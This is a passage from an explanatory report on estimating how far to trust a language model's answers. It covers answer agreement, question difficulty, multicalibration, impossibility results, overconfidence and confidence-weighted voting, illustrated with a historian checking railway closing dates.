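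On most tasks, the gap grew on correct trials as the task became easier, but shrank on wrong ones. For Qwen on the contrast task, the slopes were +8.08 for correct trials and −1.11 for wrong ones. A large gap is therefore especially good evidence of a correct answer when the trial is easy, which is the interaction in the regression above. But in more complex scenes, where the models counted objects in blurred images or checked whether an object was present, the gap on wrong trials stayed flat or grew as the images became clearer, so the size of the interaction has to be measured for each kind of question.

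This study tested logits, not agreement, but the two are closely related for short answers. If a model answers in one token and chooses between two options, the share of calls that return its preferred answer at temperature T is σ(gap/T), where the gap is the difference between the two options' logits. At T = 1, a gap of 2 means 88% agreement. With unlimited samples, agreement would therefore rank the answers exactly as the gap does. Ten calls would lose much of the detail, since gaps of 5 and 10 would both nearly always produce ten matching answers. This relationship does not hold for models that reason before answering, because each call may follow a different line of reasoning.

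No published study seems to fit a probability from both question difficulty and agreement among answers and then check its calibration. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, comes closest. Four models each answered 200 questions ten times, searching and reading documents as they worked. Mehta called a model consistent on a question if its ten runs used at most two different sequences of actions, and inconsistent if they used four or more. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more accurate the models were on consistent questions than on inconsistent ones.

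| Model | All questions | Easy (132) | Medium (32) | Hard (36) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 45.3 | 16.5 | 34.3 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5 | 32.8 | 6.8 | 15.0 | 8.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.1 | −0.5 | 6.4 | −5.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17.6 | 11.2 | 6.7 | −5.6 |

Holding difficulty roughly constant removed much of the advantage of consistent answers, as expected if consistency is partly a sign of an easy question. With difficulty as a continuous control, consistency still predicted accuracy for three of the four models. The exception was Claude, which was consistent and correct on 68% of the questions, leaving little variation to predict.

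The negative figures for hard questions are at least partly due to strict scoring. In 61 cases a model was consistent on a hard question, and 52 of those answers were marked wrong. About 30% of the 52 were correct answers in a slightly different form, such as "Pasek and Paul" for "Pasek & Paul". With more lenient scoring, consistency was an advantage of 9 to 16 points for every model.

Mehta probably also controlled for too much. Mehta measured a question's difficulty by its average score across the same four models, including the one under study, so controlling for difficulty partly controls for the outcome. Bao and colleagues avoided this by leaving that model out. Mehta also compared sequences of actions, which can differ even when the final answers match.

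Two other studies pair question difficulty with a model's self-assessment instead of with agreement. *Latent Confidence Alignment for LLM Self-Assessment* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares a model's self-assessment with the error rate implied by item response theory. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) tests whether self-assessments from 12 models predict correctness after controlling for difficulty ratings.

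Adding a second signal to agreement doesn't reliably help. Mehta combined agreement with stated confidence on 100 questions, and AUROC fell slightly for all three models. *How Language Models Fail* (2026) added token-level uncertainty to agreement on 198 GPQA questions. Failure prediction improved a little for each of three models, but the confidence interval for every improvement included zero. When Ding averaged the rankings from agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 questions, calibration error fell from 0.30 to 0.13, but the correlation with correctness stayed the same. Averaged ranks centre on 0.5, and mini gets about half of GPQA right, so the lower calibration error may have little to do with better information.

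### Screening the topic first

A forum post by an engineering manager, *A Black-Box Procedure for LLM Confidence in Critical Applications*, proposes a rougher way to use both kinds of evidence without any fitting:

1. Turn web search off and ask the model a simple question on the same topic, one whose answer is easy to check. If the model can't answer, don't use it for this topic.
2. If it can, turn search on, ask the real question five times in separate conversations and see how much the answers vary.

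A test of this method covered eight sports leagues and four models, with 640 questions in all. The real question was how many hours of play a league had in one season, and the simple one was the winning score in a final. Accuracy meant closeness to the true number, and stability was 1 minus the ratio of the five answers' standard deviation to their mean. Across 64 sets of answers, stability explained 94% of the variation in average accuracy (R² = 0.94). Without the 12 sets in which the model had declined the simple question, it explained 99.5%. The models' stated confidence explained 2%.

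The 99.5% is weaker evidence than it seems because accuracy and stability partly measure the same thing. If four of five answers are exactly right and the fifth is 30% too low, average accuracy is 94% and stability is 86%. If the fifth is 10% too low, they are 98% and 95%. Any set of mostly correct answers with one outlier will fall near the same line. The relationship can fail only when a model repeats the same wrong number. This happened for the least-known leagues, where some models overestimated the number of games every time. The paper describes its results as hypothesis-generating, and they don't show how often a date or a name would be correct.

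The screening step is still sensible because it catches some topics on which agreement is misleading. But it depends on the model declining to answer when it doesn't know, and Gemini 3 Flash guessed for every league, including those it consistently got wrong. The historian should therefore check whether the simple answer is correct, for example by asking about a neighbouring station whose opening date the archive has already confirmed. With enough such checks, the historian could also measure separate success rates for topics that pass and topics that fail, and use those rates as baselines in the odds update.

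## What the number can support for a single call

The historian's calculation gave the closing date, 1964, a probability of 0.875. That figure describes answers with similar agreement across samples, given to questions of similar difficulty. But 1964 also belongs to many other groups, such as short answers, answers about branch lines, dates in the 1960s, and answers to questions asked in English. The share of correct answers can differ in each of these groups, even when the confidence is perfectly calibrated overall.

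### One answer in several groups

Suppose 1,000 answers about closing dates all have a confidence of 0.8, and 800 of them are correct. The table shows the share of correct answers by type of line and by the date the model gave, with 250 answers in each combination.

| | Date in the 1960s | Earlier date | All dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Branch lines | 84% | 46% | 65% |
| Main lines | 96% | 94% | 95% |
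| All lines | 90% | 70% | 80% |

The 0.8 is 15 points too high for branch lines and 15 points too low for main lines, and the two errors cancel. For a branch line with a date in the 1960s, the historian could defend 0.80, 0.65, 0.90 or 0.84, depending on the reference class. The 0.84 uses the most information, but narrow groups contain few labelled questions. Five topics, two languages, three answer lengths and four difficulty bands make 120 combinations, so 1,200 labelled questions leave an average of ten for each. If the true share is 0.8, an estimate from ten labels has a standard error of 0.13.

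*Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026) reports a real case of such cancelling errors. For Qwen3-8B's answers on computer security with a confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1%, close to the 74.7% of answers that were correct. But when the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible answers, only 50.0% were correct, compared with 90.6% of the rest. This is one subject and one confidence band, picked as an illustration, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

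Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026), in *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, measure how calibration varies across questions without needing a list of groups. Their method learns to place questions with similar confidence errors near each other, then averages the errors among neighbours. They tested 12 base models (models without the later training that turns them into assistants) on four datasets. In 18 of the 48 combinations, calibration error in the worst region exceeded the overall error by at least 0.06, and that region held 41% of the test questions on average. Isotonic regression improved overall calibration but often made it worse in regions where it had been good.

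Calibration can also depend on the language of the question. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) reports that, in the models it tested, the last layer gave the best-calibrated confidence in English, but an earlier layer did better for nearly all other languages. A map fitted on English questions may therefore fail for questions in Welsh.

### Calibration within groups

Multicalibration asks for calibration inside every group on a chosen list. With G = 1 for answers in a group, the condition is

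E[Z | C = c, G = 1] = c, for every group on the list and every confidence c

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) introduced multicalibration, which requires estimates to be calibrated within each group on a list, to prevent a kind of discrimination that ordinary calibration allows. For example, a bank could give everyone in a poor district the district's average chance of repaying a loan. Those estimates would be calibrated for the district but would hurt the residents who are good risks. The groups may overlap, and in practice the condition allows small errors, with a looser limit for small groups.

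Detommaso, Bertran and colleagues (2024), in *Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs*, applied the idea to language models. The basic procedure is a loop:

1. For every pairing of a group with a confidence level, compute the gap between the share correct and the confidence.
2. Square each gap and multiply it by the pairing's share of all answers.
3. Take the pairing with the largest result and move its confidences by the gap.
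4. Repeat until all the gaps are small.

In the example, the loop moves branch lines from 0.8 to 0.65 and main lines from 0.8 to 0.95. Each step lowers the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.15² ≈ 0.011, so the score falls from 0.16 to 0.1375. The loop then takes the 1960s dates at confidence 0.65 and moves them to their share correct, 0.84. These are exactly the branch-line answers from the 1960s, a combination nobody listed as a group. Moving the remaining branch-line answers to 0.46 brings the Brier score to 0.119.

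With few labels, the loop fits noise in tiny groups. A safer option, which Detommaso and colleagues also describe, is a logistic regression with one extra term per group. The historian could add a term for branch lines to the regression on difficulty and agreement. On the data used for the fit, each group's average confidence would then equal its share of correct answers, though the two may still differ at particular confidence levels.

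The choice of groups to list depends partly on what people care about and partly on what predicts errors. Detommaso and colleagues clustered questions by their embeddings and also had the language model answer yes/no questions about each one. Fedorova and colleagues added groups based on the model's reasoning, such as whether it contained expressions of doubt or revised claims. On four benchmarks, adding these groups lowered the Brier score by 4.5 to 15.0% compared with using topics alone, while calibration within topics stayed about the same.

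### Why no method can guarantee the individual case

The list can't contain every possible group, because one of them consists of all the wrong answers, and the share correct there is 0. We can fairly demand calibration only for groups we can identify beforehand. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate this with a forecaster who gives ten winter days an 80% chance of rain in one city and a 20% chance in another. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor complains that the forecaster gave its sunny days a much higher chance of rain, even though they were as sunny as the other city's. But nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny, so the forecaster did nothing wrong.

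A method that predicts ranges, such as how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure, can be right for 95% of patients overall and still be wrong for everyone under 25. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) studied whether such a method can at least protect every large group. Suppose one wants 95% accuracy in every group that makes up at least a tenth of patients. A crude solution is to widen the ranges until only 0.5% fail overall. Even if all the failures fall in one such group, at most 5% of its ranges fail. They prove that no method that works for all possible data can do essentially better than this.

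*Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?* (Barber, 2020) considers intervals meant to contain the probability of a yes/no outcome, such as correctness, for one case. Suppose every question has a true success probability of 0.8. By Barber's formula, an interval that contains the true probability 90% of the time without any assumptions must be at least 0.75 wide on average, however many labelled questions there are. Each question appears only once, with a result of 1 or 0, so the data would look the same if 80% of the questions had a probability of 1 and the rest had a probability of 0.

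Repeated calls are an exception because they repeat the question. Grading 100 calls would give the success rate on the historian's question with a standard error of about 0.04, but the grader would already need to know the date.

Similarly, Zhao, Ma and Ermon (2020) prove in *Individual Calibration with Randomized Forecasting* that, for numerical forecasts, no test on a finite dataset can confirm that a fixed forecasting rule is calibrated for each individual case. All these results concern methods that assume nothing about the data. A success curve gives much more precise estimates because it assumes that questions of similar difficulty have similar success rates, so that precision can be trusted only as far as the assumption holds.

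### Overconfidence on hard questions

Difficulty is the grouping that matters most here. In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. They built one set, LifeEval, to vary only difficulty. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has reached, and asks the model to guess the age at death. The model also states how likely its guess is to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. American life tables supply the actual probability.

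For guesses within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. Within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability 92.0%. So the models were overconfident on the hardest version of the task and underconfident on the easiest. The effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models:

| | Reasoning models | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 53.5% | 66.5% |
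| Average probability of being right | 54.2% | 52.8% |
| Calibration error | 0.037 | 0.150 |
| Slope of overconfidence against difficulty | 0.17 | 0.73 |

A slope of 1 would mean that confidence ignores difficulty entirely. Claude Haiku 3, the worst case, had a slope of 0.996.

A careless analysis can produce this pattern even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Suppose a coin lands heads 80% of the time, and someone predicts heads with a confidence of 0.8 on each of 100 tosses. About 80 of the predictions will come true, so the confidence is calibrated. But if 80 tosses land heads and we label those "easy" and the 20 tails "hard", the forecaster looks underconfident by 20 points on the easy tosses and overconfident by 80 points on the hard ones.

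The same thing happens in a milder form when researchers sort questions by a model's own results. Suppose a model has a 0.8 chance of answering each question correctly, and the confidence assigned to each answer is also 0.8. Researchers run each question five times and label it hard if at most three answers are correct. About 26% of the questions qualify, and the average share correct on them is 0.55, so the confidence looks 25 points too high. On the other questions it looks 9 points too low. Sorting by one set of calls and measuring on another removes the problem in this example. Sorting by other models' errors is riskier than it looks, since a question can be hard for all of them only because the obvious answer turned out to be wrong. The safest measure of difficulty is one that was available before anyone graded an answer.

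LifeEval passes this test. Age, sex and the allowed margin determine the difficulty in advance, and the prompt includes all three. The researchers compared confidence with the probability from the life tables, not with individual deaths, so luck doesn't affect the scoring.

Michael and colleagues' comparison between their other question sets is weaker evidence, because they used the models' scores to judge which sets were hard. GPT-4o's confidence was 86% on logic questions from the law school admission test, where it got 36% right, and 79% on a reading test, where it got 93% right. Those gaps are too large to be due to chance. But the sets differ in subject and format as well as difficulty, so difficulty may not be the cause.

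Some models had probably memorized the life tables. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a judge, found strong signs of this in 72% of DeepSeek-R1's answers. The pattern held among answers without such signs, though three of the reasoning models had only 35 to 45 of these. Claude Sonnet 3.7 had 692, and its slope was still only 0.18, so memorization doesn't fully explain why reasoning models did better. The study measured stated confidence, and the errors in a score based on agreement may follow a different pattern.

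### Choosing questions and choosing answers

The historian might use a confidence score to decide which dates to check in the archive, or to choose between 1867 and 1876. A score can be excellent for the first decision and useless for the second. The difficulty baseline, for example, can help only with deciding which dates to check.

Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, tested how well several scores serve the second. They counted how often a correct answer had a higher confidence than a wrong answer to the same question. They then used confidence to weight votes. If the historian's six calls for 1867 each had a confidence of 0.3 and the three for 1876 each had 0.7, then 1876 would win by 2.1 to 1.8. (Their actual method first rescales the confidences within each question.)

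The table shows averages for nine models and four benchmarks. The last column shows how many fewer calls ten weighted votes needed than a plain vote with the same accuracy.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Correct answer ranked higher | Calls saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model rates its answer 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Model rates its answer from 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
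| Probability of the whole text | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| P(True) | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The best-calibrated score was the least useful for voting, and P(True) was the most useful. With ten calls each, weighting by P(True) raised accuracy by only 1.1% relative to a plain vote. The 46% saving in calls overstates this benefit, because extra plain votes add so little accuracy at that point. A gain of about 1% is hard to detect on one benchmark, which also explains why *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* found no significant benefit from weighting in any single comparison.

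### Voting on questions a model usually gets wrong

Bahuguna's study of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B on GPQA Diamond shows how different the two uses can be. The 64 answers per question gave the following results:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one call | 34.2% | 27.3% |
| Accuracy of a 64-call vote | 36.9% | 31.3% |
| Questions on which voting lowered accuracy | 56.6% | 65.7% |
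| Accuracy with the agreement gate | 36.8% | 31.2% |
| Average calls with the agreement gate | 40.4 | 45.6 |
| Accuracy with the best number of votes for each question | 48.6% | 44.0% |

Voting lowered accuracy on most questions but raised it slightly overall, because some gains were very large, up to 70 points on one question. Bahuguna registered a prediction that voting would lower accuracy on at least a third of questions, and it held on 151 questions set aside for the test.

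The 56.6% counts even tiny losses, so it is less alarming than it sounds. If a model gets a question right in 2% of calls, voting lowers its chance of a correct answer to zero. Qwen's 64-call vote was wrong on 63% of the questions, and nearly all of these count as harmed only because at least one of the 64 calls was correct. The figure mostly reflects that these questions were too hard for the model.

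Bahuguna tested two rules, or gates, for deciding when to vote, based on signals that take little compute. The agreement gate draws eight answers, returns the most common one if at least six match, and otherwise takes a 64-call vote. Its accuracy was within 0.2 points of always taking a 64-call vote. It had little chance to do better, because an answer that wins six of eight calls will nearly always win the larger vote too. The gate saved about 37% of calls for Qwen, much as early stopping saved calls in Ding's simulation.

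The other gate averaged token entropy over the whole text of four answers, and it didn't noticeably improve accuracy either. Qwen's texts averaged 602 tokens, only one of which was the answer letter, so the average mostly reflected how predictable the rest of the wording was. The accuracy in the table's last row can't be achieved in practice, because it comes from choosing the number of votes after seeing the results. Bahuguna estimates that perfect choices would gain 10 to 12 points over a single call for Qwen and 11 to 14 for Llama.

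A third signal is the margin of the answer letter, which is the log-probability of the chosen letter minus that of the most likely other letter. Bahuguna measured it on 64 new answers per question from Qwen. Across all questions, 82.0% of correct answers and 76.2% of wrong ones had a margin above 10, a difference of 5.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 9.9). Between correct and wrong answers to the same question, the difference was −1.4 points (−5.0 to 2.2), which is indistinguishable from zero. The margin therefore helps a little in deciding which questions to trust the model on, but there is no sign that it helps in choosing among answers to the same question.

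This is probably because the model has already settled on an answer in its reasoning by the time it writes the letter. Even answers that disagreed with the most common one had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of more than 700 million to one. Taubenfeld and colleagues found that P(True) did distinguish between answers to the same question, perhaps because the model assesses the finished reasoning, but they used other models and benchmarks. Bahuguna's margin result comes from one model, and an attempt to repeat it on a second failed because too many answers hit the output limit.

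### Checks before use

Before relying on a confidence, the historian should test it on labelled questions that played no part in the fitting.

The first check sorts the test questions into three or four bands by predicted difficulty and compares the average confidence with the share correct in each band. If a band has 50 questions and a true share correct of 0.7, chance alone can easily produce a gap of 0.13, so only larger gaps are clear evidence of a problem. If the confidence is too high in the hardest band and too low in the easiest, it responds too weakly to difficulty, and the regression needs refitting. The same comparison works for topic, language and answer length where there are enough labels.

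The test should also use whole families of questions that were kept out of the fitting data. If 30 of the labelled dates come from one railway company's official history, a random split puts some of them in the fitting data and others in the test data. The test then gives little evidence about other companies' lines, and calibration can get worse on new material, as it did for Zhou and colleagues' predictors.

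The next step is to count the confident errors, for example the wrong answers on which at least nine of ten calls agreed. Dividing that count by the number of all answers with that much agreement gives an error rate to compare with the rate among all answers. Each confident error is also worth reading, because some will turn out to be mistakes in the answer key or correct answers in an unexpected form.

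All of this has to be repeated after any change to the model, the prompt or the sampling settings. In one test by Michael and colleagues, models rated their confidence in prepared answers, 52% of which were correct. Average confidence was 60% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 96% for its successor, Claude Sonnet 4. A recalibration map fitted to the older model would have been badly wrong for the newer one. A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared the stated confidence of 15 leading models and found that the most accurate one was not the best calibrated.

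A test with no errors also gives only an upper limit on the error rate. Suppose the historian checks 300 answers that passed the agreement threshold and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 0.05, so the result supports only an error rate below about 1%, at 95% confidence. In general, n cases without an error support a rate below about 3/n, so supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without an error. One error among the 300 would raise the limit to 1.6%. If only 60 of the 300 were hard questions, the limit for those would be about 5%, even with no errors. These limits assume that the cases are independent and resemble the questions the historian will ask next. Dates copied from one website may not be independent, because they may share the same mistakes.
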